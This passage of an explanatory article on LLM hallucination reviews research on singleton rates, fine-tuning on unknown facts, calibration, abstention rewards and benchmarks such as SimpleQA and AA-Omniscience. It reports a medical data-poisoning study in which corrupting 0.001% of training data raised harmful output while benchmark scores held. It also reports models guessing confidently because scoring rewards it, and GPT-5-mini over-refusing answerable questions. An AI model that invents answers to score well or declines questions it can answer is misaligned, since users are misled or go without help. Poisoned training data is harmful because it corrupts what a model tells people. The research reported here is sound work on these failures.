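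### Experiments with the singleton rate

The singleton rate of a full pretraining corpus is hard to vary, so researchers have used smaller models and artificial data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the increase wasn't steeper, because the bound subtracts miscalibration.

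They then deliberately miscalibrated some models. In one set of runs, they gave extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of the training set, without changing the singleton rate. In some cases this halved the rate of false records. When they gave every record the extra weight, the effect disappeared because the relative frequencies were the same as before.

In the second part of the study, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned (further trained) T5 and GPT-2, two families of small language models from around 2020, on 10,000 invented biographies with details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer false statements. For the smaller T5 model, trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. False statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions held steady.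 Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the rate of false statements stayed high.

The 40% figure measures what the model writes without a prompt, so a model that keeps returning to a few well-learned biographies will score well without having learned anything new. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts. Timing also mattered, though nobody has confidently explained why. Late repetition helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models worse. Early repetition reduced false statements in GPT-2 by 8–10% and had almost no effect on the final rate in T5. Repeating facts both early and late had little effect on any of the four models. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so 8–10% is probably a better guide than 40%, if either figure carries over to large models.

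The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. The journal lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", initials and affiliations that match Kalai and Vempala. They knew the theory very well, but their approval is not an independent check on it.

A later test used larger models and facts that do have a pattern. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They built training sets of equal size and varied the share of singletons, examples whose chemical system (set of elements) appeared only once, from none to all. They then tested whether the models could name materials added to a public database after the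 training data ended. More singletons led to more correct discoveries in both models, and a similar experiment with DNA sequences gave the same result.

Hallucinations rose as well. The researchers checked this with gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, and both correct and false proposals became more common as the singleton rate rose. Their theory predicts this trade-off. If half of the plausible unseen candidates are true, a model can expect one discovery for each hallucination among them. When they trained on the same examples three or five times, calibration worsened at high singleton rates and discoveries no longer increased with the rate. Their definition of a singleton is looser than the theorem's, because a chemical system seen once can contain several materials. Still, the study suggests that a model that never goes beyond its training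 data will also miss true answers.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2024 that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggests that the problem has no solution. The OpenAI preprint cites three other publications that call hallucination inevitable, but argues that this is true only of base models. Somebody could easily build a program that never hallucinates, using a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else.

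Such a program is badly calibrated by the theorem's measure, δ, which compares what a model writes with what people wrote in the training text. This differs from calibrated confidence, which helps a model decide when to abstain. A system can estimate its confidence well, withhold every doubtful answer, and so write "I don't know" far more often than people do. Its δ will then be large, and the minimum no longer applies. The reply is slightly too broad even for base models, because one that only recited its training text would make no errors either, though it would be a poor model of language.

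The preprint also cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for any error rate above zero, there are collections of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however little of the language it covers. These collections are mathematical constructions, so the result gives no error rate for a chatbot.

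The preprint's reply refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it doesn't establish how many correct answers a useful system would have to give up. The database program gives up nearly all of them. Post-training can make a model guess less than its base model does, but the way developers score models often encourages guessing again.

### Adding, repeating and removing data

Adding data helps most when a subject has a limited number of facts and the data can cover them all. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times. The singleton rate for capitals is zero, so the theorem sets no minimum. For open-ended subjects, more text supplies some missing facts but also adds new people and events that appear only once, so the singleton rate may barely fall. Frequent mention removes only this cause of invention. The *Nature* paper notes that models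 invent references even though most publications appear in several places.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text is of limited use, because they record what their writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model has failed to learn. If half the birthday answers in the corpus were "I don't know", spread evenly across people, a calibrated model would abstain half the time about everyone, including well-known people such as Einstein. It would make fewer errors but also give fewer right answers, and the answers it did give would be no more reliable.

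Repeating data can mislead anyone who watches only the singleton rate. If a developer copies every notice in the collection of ten, none is a singleton, but the model still has no birthday for anyone outside the collection. The estimate fails because the copies are not independent draws. A second, independent source for Ann's birthday does suggest that the data cover more of the people who get mentioned. Miao and Kearns reduced false statements by repeating selected examples, but this worked through miscalibration and supplied no missing facts. Their result leads them to question the routine removal of duplicates, though they acknowledge that too much repetition could harm a model's ability to learn general rules, which they did not test.

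Removing false statements from the data should reduce the errors that a model copies, but it does not lower the minimum, which already assumes clean data. Removing the singletons would probably backfire. Without the notices for Ann, Ben and Carl, the collection has a singleton rate of zero, and a model trained on it might seldom bring up obscure people by itself. But users would still ask for Ann's birthday, and the model would have to guess a date that it could have learned. Removing singletons might also lead to fewer discoveries, since Uzunoglu and colleagues' models made the fewest when the training data had no singletons.

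For facts that are in the training data, Kalai and Vempala suggest having the model consult a database when it answers. They argue that this can help even if the database contains only the training data, because a model of limited size may not retain all of it.

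## Training on unfamiliar and false facts

Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, which developers often try to fill by fine-tuning. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its own guidelines. Experiments since 2024 show that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it learned earlier. A model may also learn errors from false text in its training data and repeat them.

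### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Many researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up, because it trains the model to give answers unsupported by anything it has learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

The researchers first tested what the model knew by asking it each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They then sorted the facts into four groups. A fact was "highly known" if the model's preferred answer was always right and "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes. It was "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only when they sampled less likely answers, and "unknown" if it never appeared.

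They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the unknown facts did little harm until the model had learned them. After that, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models from the Qwen and Llama families, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the models on known facts kept out of the training set. The smallest model's accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained this model on known facts only, its accuracy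 stayed stable.

These errors are a kind of forgetting, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied when models start making a different error, such as giving a wrong birthday for someone missing from the training data. They trained small models on biographies of made-up people and tested them throughout training on people who were not in the data. At first the models learned only how common each birthplace or employer was. Once they started to learn which details belonged to which person, they also started giving confident wrong answers about people outside the data, though they were less confident than they were about people in it.

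### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. Fine-tuning may teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, new facts may use up limited storage, or new facts may interfere with old ones about similar things. To test these, the researchers taught a model the countries of made-up places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. The first two explanations predict similar drops in both cases, so the result supports interference.

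They also tried intermediate names, with 10,000 new facts for each type. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities, with 1 as the maximum similarity.

| Type of new name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
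| Realistic name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a list of numbers representing each subject, its key, to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys, ρ. After *M* new facts, the probability of forgetting an old one is approximately

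*g*(*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*))), where *S* = *M* × the average of ρ².

Here *m* is the old answer's original lead over the closest competing answer, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), *d* is the number of dimensions in a key, and *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting increases with the number of new facts and the amount of overlap.

The formula puts the table's four rows in the right order, but it works less well when the number of facts changes. If we use the table's similarities as ρ, *S* is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for ten thousand realistic names. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and the similarity they measured may overstate the overlap that matters.

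Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, link these errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each word of its input. They taught models about some made-up people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about others. When all the training questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a few unfamiliar examples greatly reduced accuracy if there were no familiar ones of the same kind. The models gave less weight to the person's name, and the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

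Other results suggest that the damage is in the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while recall of old facts collapsed, and they attribute the loss to the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues produced almost all of the damage by training only those layers. Yet Dang and colleagues reduced the errors by keeping the output of the attention layers close to what it was before training. These findings may be compatible, because changes in the feed-forward layers alter what later attention layers receive. It is also unclear how much knowledge a model loses. Dang and colleagues restored much of the accuracy with a few familiar examples, even for attributes that the examples didn't cover, so the model probably still stored many of the facts.

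### Remedies during fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is early stopping, ending training once accuracy on held-out questions peaks. It worked for Gekhman and colleagues because the model learned the unknown facts late, but stopping early also leaves most of those facts unlearned. Early stopping may not work when all the training data is new. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on new people erased much of the model's old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing in biographies from pretraining recovered only part of the lost knowledge.

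Developers can also filter out the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that this made longer training safer without lowering the best accuracy. In Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model, accuracy on held-out facts was 95.8% after training on known facts alone, compared with 78% after training on the mixture. However, a model trained this way learns nothing new. Sorting the facts also takes a lot of computing. Kaplan and colleagues ran each question 20 times, or 320,000 runs for the 16,000 training facts alone. Filtering too strictly can hurt as well, because Gekhman and colleagues got better results from "maybe known" facts than from "highly known" ones.

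Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the answers to the unknown questions to "I don't know". The model then answered fewer questions but got a larger share of those right, and longer training no longer made it less accurate. These labels matched what this model had failed to learn, unlike an "I don't know" on a web page, so another model would need new labels.

Two of Kaplan and colleagues' remedies avoid sorting every fact. One is to train only the attention layers. The other, self-distillation, first trains the model briefly on known facts and freezes a copy of it. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities drift from the copy's. The training loss becomes

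*L* = *L*(task) + λ *L*(drift),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Self-distillation preserved most of the old facts and still taught the new ones.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |

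Kaplan and colleagues found smaller differences when they fine-tuned the same model on more ordinary data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, while self-distillation raised it by 3.1 points. The 15-point loss in the main experiment is probably larger than a typical developer would see, because half the facts in that experiment were unknown.

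As a remedy, Dang and colleagues propose putting familiar facts at the end of training. They took training data made up entirely of unfamiliar facts and replaced the last 20% with familiar ones. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples in shuffled order. This takes little effort, since a developer needs to identify only a modest number of familiar facts.

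Even when fine-tuning does no damage, it can be a poor way to add facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names.

### False text in the corpus

The new facts in the experiments above were true, or at least consistent, and the errors appeared elsewhere. Other researchers have added false statements to training data to see whether models learn them. In 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated a data-poisoning attack by adding medical misinformation to a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly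 raised the risk of medical harm. A statistically significant increase can still be small, and the study assessed harmful content in the models' output, not harm to patients.

Standard tests may not reveal the problem. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which appears to describe the same study, notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks.

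A share of 0.001% is one word in 100,000, or ten million words in a corpus of a trillion. The attack targeted particular medical topics. If a topic made up 0.01% of the corpus, an attack on that topic that corrupted 0.001% of the corpus would corrupt a tenth of the training text about it. The share within a topic therefore probably matters more than the share of the whole corpus.

This also helps explain why models get so much right despite ordinary errors on the web. If 3% of pages give the wrong year for a treaty and the rest agree on the right one, a model that gives its most probable answer will usually be correct. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, cite earlier work that found that 2–3% of factual claims in common web collections are false, a far larger share than in the attack. They argue that this error rate sets a minimum for hallucinations,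 however much data there is. That would be true of a model that repeated every claim as often as it read it, but a model that gives its most probable answer can make fewer errors.

An invented disease has no such competition, because nobody else writes about it. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye-related skin condition called "bixonimania". According to Smithsonian magazine, they posted two blog articles and two preprints about it, under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Within weeks, according to Futurism, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were discussing the condition as if it were real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper.

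The chatbots repeated this falsehood rather than inventing it. They more likely found the preprints by searching the web than learned the falsehood in training, because a few weeks is very little time for new text to enter a corpus and reach the public in a new model.

### Whether published inventions return through training

Many people worry about a loop in which a model invents something, an author publishes it, and a later model learns it from the publication. Mohsin and colleagues warn that errors in text written by one model can become entrenched in the next, but they do not test this. Parts of the loop have good support, since the audits found invented references in published papers and Alber and colleagues' result suggests that a model can absorb false text. But neither the audits nor Alber and colleagues traced an invention from one model's output through publication to another model's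 answers.

The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), which examined reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for its final answer and so does nothing to discourage false statements in its reasoning. Hallucinated facts appeared in 25–55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning. Training made the models much better at recalling the hallucinated facts they had generated, but had almost no effect on their recall of comparable ones they had not generated. The effect was strongest on hard questions, and it was no weaker for facts the models went on to reject. So a model can learn from its own hallucinations, at least when it trains on them directly and without delay.

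Invented references are much rarer in published papers. Even on SSRN, the worst affected collection in Zhao and colleagues' audit, they made up an estimated 2% of references at most. If a model trained on such papers reproduced references exactly as often as they appeared there, copied inventions would be just as rare in its output. Laboratory studies have found far higher rates of invented references, so copying can explain only a small part of the problem at present. A model may not even retain an invented title that appeared only once in its training data.

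The risk is greater for individual titles that spread. When several authors cite an invented paper and a citation database then lists it, the title appears repeatedly with little or nothing to contradict it. The overall percentage of false text in a corpus doesn't measure this risk, because a few hundred copies of one title would barely change the percentage but could be enough for a model to learn the title.

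### What filtering the corpus would cost

A filter for false text would have to be extremely accurate to prevent the kind of harm Alber and colleagues found. If 0.1% of a corpus were targeted misinformation, a filter that caught 99% of it would still leave about 0.001% of the corpus, which was enough to cause harm in their study.

False alarms are just as much of a problem. Suppose 0.001% of documents are false and the filter wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones. It will throw out about 1,000 sound documents for every false one in the corpus. Losing 1% of a corpus may not matter much for widely reported facts, which appear in many other documents. But a filter that checks claims against other sources is most likely to reject obscure claims, including facts that appear only once, because it can't confirm them.

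## Tests that reward guessing

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without web search. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know. The researchers blame tests that give no credit for answering "I don't know", because a model that guesses will score higher on them than one that abstains.

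### When a guess pays

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. On average, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7*L*.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Average score for guessing when 30% sure | Score for abstaining | Better choice | Guess only if more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Guess | 0% sure |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | Abstain | 50% sure |
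| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | Abstain | 75% sure |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | Abstain | 90% sure |

The last column comes from the same sum for a model with any confidence *p*. Guessing beats abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. Without a penalty for errors, *t* is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores more on average than "I don't know". Exams with five options per question sometimes deduct a quarter of a point for an error. That sets *t* at one fifth, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

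A test can also give zero points for errors and partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the same threshold as with a 3-point penalty for errors. Subtracting the abstention credit *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this scheme into the penalty scheme.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but overstating how many people an elevator can hold could be dangerous. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring in the question, for example by telling the model that an error loses one point and that it should abstain if its confidence is below 50%. They call this an open rubric.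 With the usual closed rubric, the model isn't told the penalty for an error.

### Ten popular tests

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included science and mathematics exams, a test of how well models follow instructions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken fix.

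The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so a guess can score higher there too.

Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports calibration error, but this is a poor substitute for a penalty. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong, and has the worst possible calibration error if they are all correct.

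Kalai and colleagues looked at only ten tests, and they checked the leaderboards in June 2025. Less prominent tests do give credit for abstaining. In one test of social bias, for instance, the right answer to many questions is that there isn't enough information to tell. But the popular tests are the ones developers such as Google and OpenAI publish results for.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

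For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran their own comparison of the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only right answers earned credit, so the models should make their best guess.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
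| GPT-5-mini | Scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate. It had trailed under the usual scoring only because it abstained.

The table also shows the downside of this caution. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of those it gave when it was free to decline. So it had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. It had also declined some that it could have answered, a fault known as over-refusal. Those made up about a quarter of all the questions it got right when told to guess, though some must have been lucky guesses.

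### A consistency check on four models

Kalai and colleagues next tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adding a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again on SimpleQA.

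The table gives the results when the questions did not mention scoring. Each model's error rate is its accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.2 |
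| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

The check prevented between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy score. The last column is also the penalty per error at which the check leaves the score unchanged. If the penalty is more than about half a point, the check improves all four scores, even when the models aren't told about the penalty.

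Stating in the question that an error would lose one point changed how the models answered, with no retraining. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The check then added 0.04 to Grok 4's score, compared with 0.19 when the question didn't state the penalty.

With stated scoring, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties, including zero. The gain at zero was only one or two points of accuracy, and it came from a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

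At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They generally declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still answered too many.

These experiments show that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard and that current models respond to a stated penalty. The experiments involved no training, so they do not show that scoring caused the models' habits. Kalai and colleagues assume that developers choose data, methods and models partly by their scores, which is plausible but untested here. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure a model should be before it answers. A model that declines to answer when unsure after being told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

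### Confidence after post-training

A model can apply a threshold sensibly only if its confidence is roughly calibrated. Post-training often makes calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that models are overconfident after instruction tuning, which uses worked examples, and after training on human preferences.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have the same effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained on mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but on a 2024 mathematics competition its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model is 51% or 99% sure of it, so the model has no reason to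 report doubt. The competition has only 30 problems, though the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

Training on worked examples can repair the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares different ways of training the even smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data. It reports expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The error was 0.034 after training on worked examples and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The starting model's error was slightly higher than 0.135 because it was less accurate. Since the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment is better evidence that worked examples can restore calibration than that reinforcement learning destroys it.

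The result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares models that reason at length before answering. After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy before it began reasoning but a good one once it had finished. Another method, on-policy distillation, trains a model on a stronger model's assessment of its output. After this training, confidence at the end of reasoning was misleading, and keeping only the most confident answers made the results worse.

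Models also seem biased toward their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this bias when the model is in use, without retraining. Asking a model to state its confidence as a figure helps in some cases. The same paper cites one study in which the stated figures were better calibrated than the model's underlying probabilities, and another in which they were still too high.

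### Training models to abstain

*TruthRL* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that rewards can teach a model to guess. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one version, a right answer scored 1 and everything else scored −1. A hallucination and an "I don't know" in the same group therefore got the same score, and training favored neither over the other. Under this reward, the share of questions on which the model abstained soon fell to almost zero.

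In the other version, abstaining earned 0, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. During training, it abstained more often on one group of questions and less often on another, so it had not simply learned to decline more.

The same three rewards can also teach a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which the model could not recover from this. The cause is that GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If six of eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two are abstentions, with rewards of −1 and 0, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets a training signal of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7. If abstaining earns −0.9 instead, both the distance and the standard deviation shrink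 to a tenth, and the signal is still 1.7. In groups that contain only errors and abstentions, lowering the reward for abstaining therefore changes nothing as long as it stays above the reward for an error.

Early in training, groups like this dominated what the model learned about abstaining. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. The model makes no errors on those questions, but it also never learns which of them it could have answered. To fix this, KARL adjusts the reward to what the model appears to know.

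*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse theoretically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A penalty may define the right behaviour without providing a reliable way to train it. The paper notes that other researchers have met the same obstacle, which some call an "abstention trap", but that some reported successes with three-way rewards are compatible with its theory.

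A moderate reward for abstaining seems to work better than a large one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across several models and datasets, changing this reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate values cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Training the models on examples of abstention first could help them recognise more of the questions they should decline, but only when used carefully.

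Another approach has the model always answer but also state its confidence, *q*. A 2025 study by Damani and colleagues, which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* cites as the work closest to its own remedy, combined a reward for correctness with the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier score is

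*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

The expected Brier penalty is lowest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. However, correctness must carry more weight than the Brier penalty. If correctness has weight *a* and the penalty has weight *b*, a model that reports *q* = *p* has an expected reward of *ap* − *bp*(1 − *p*). A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, which can be better when *b* is larger than *a*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12.

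Better calibration may still reduce accuracy somewhat. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of calibrating a model during reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy, and proposes training reasoning and confidence separately.

### Current results on AA-Omniscience

One prominent test already penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't change it. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses a net score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

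The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that at first only four of 40 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

Scores have risen much since then, but high accuracy still often comes with a lot of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so about 37% of all GPT-5.5's responses were wrong.

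The table combines Artificial Analysis's April results with newer ones from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
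| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops the ones that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

The best of the first three models depends on the penalty for errors. GPT-5.5 leads with no penalty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with the official penalty of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 would lead with a penalty of 9, although all three would score far below zero. On the newer version, Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score because it makes less than a quarter as many errors.

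The hallucination rate alone is easy to game, since a model that declines every question scores 0%. The older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. As OpenAI points out, a model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in the language, whereas one with a little ability has to determine whether it is enough to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, 4%, but it is not among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

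Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Together these still discourage guessing. A model with accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *h* gains from answering one more question only if its chance of being right is above

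1/(2(1 − *A*) + 1 − *h*).

For Gemini 4 Carbon, this comes to about 58%. The company's separate test of legal work is stricter and gives no credit for a task if the model's work contains a material hallucination. At least one widely read leaderboard has therefore moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues want, though most of its overall score still comes from tests of whether a model completes a task.

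### Causes that scoring may not reach

Changing the tests will not change what users like, and developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. Many people would probably choose a confident answer over "I don't know", especially if they can't tell that it is wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that preference training can also make a model shift its confidence to agree with the user. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions on SimpleQA. A chatbot that declined that often would soon lose users, though few people ask questions as obscure as SimpleQA's.

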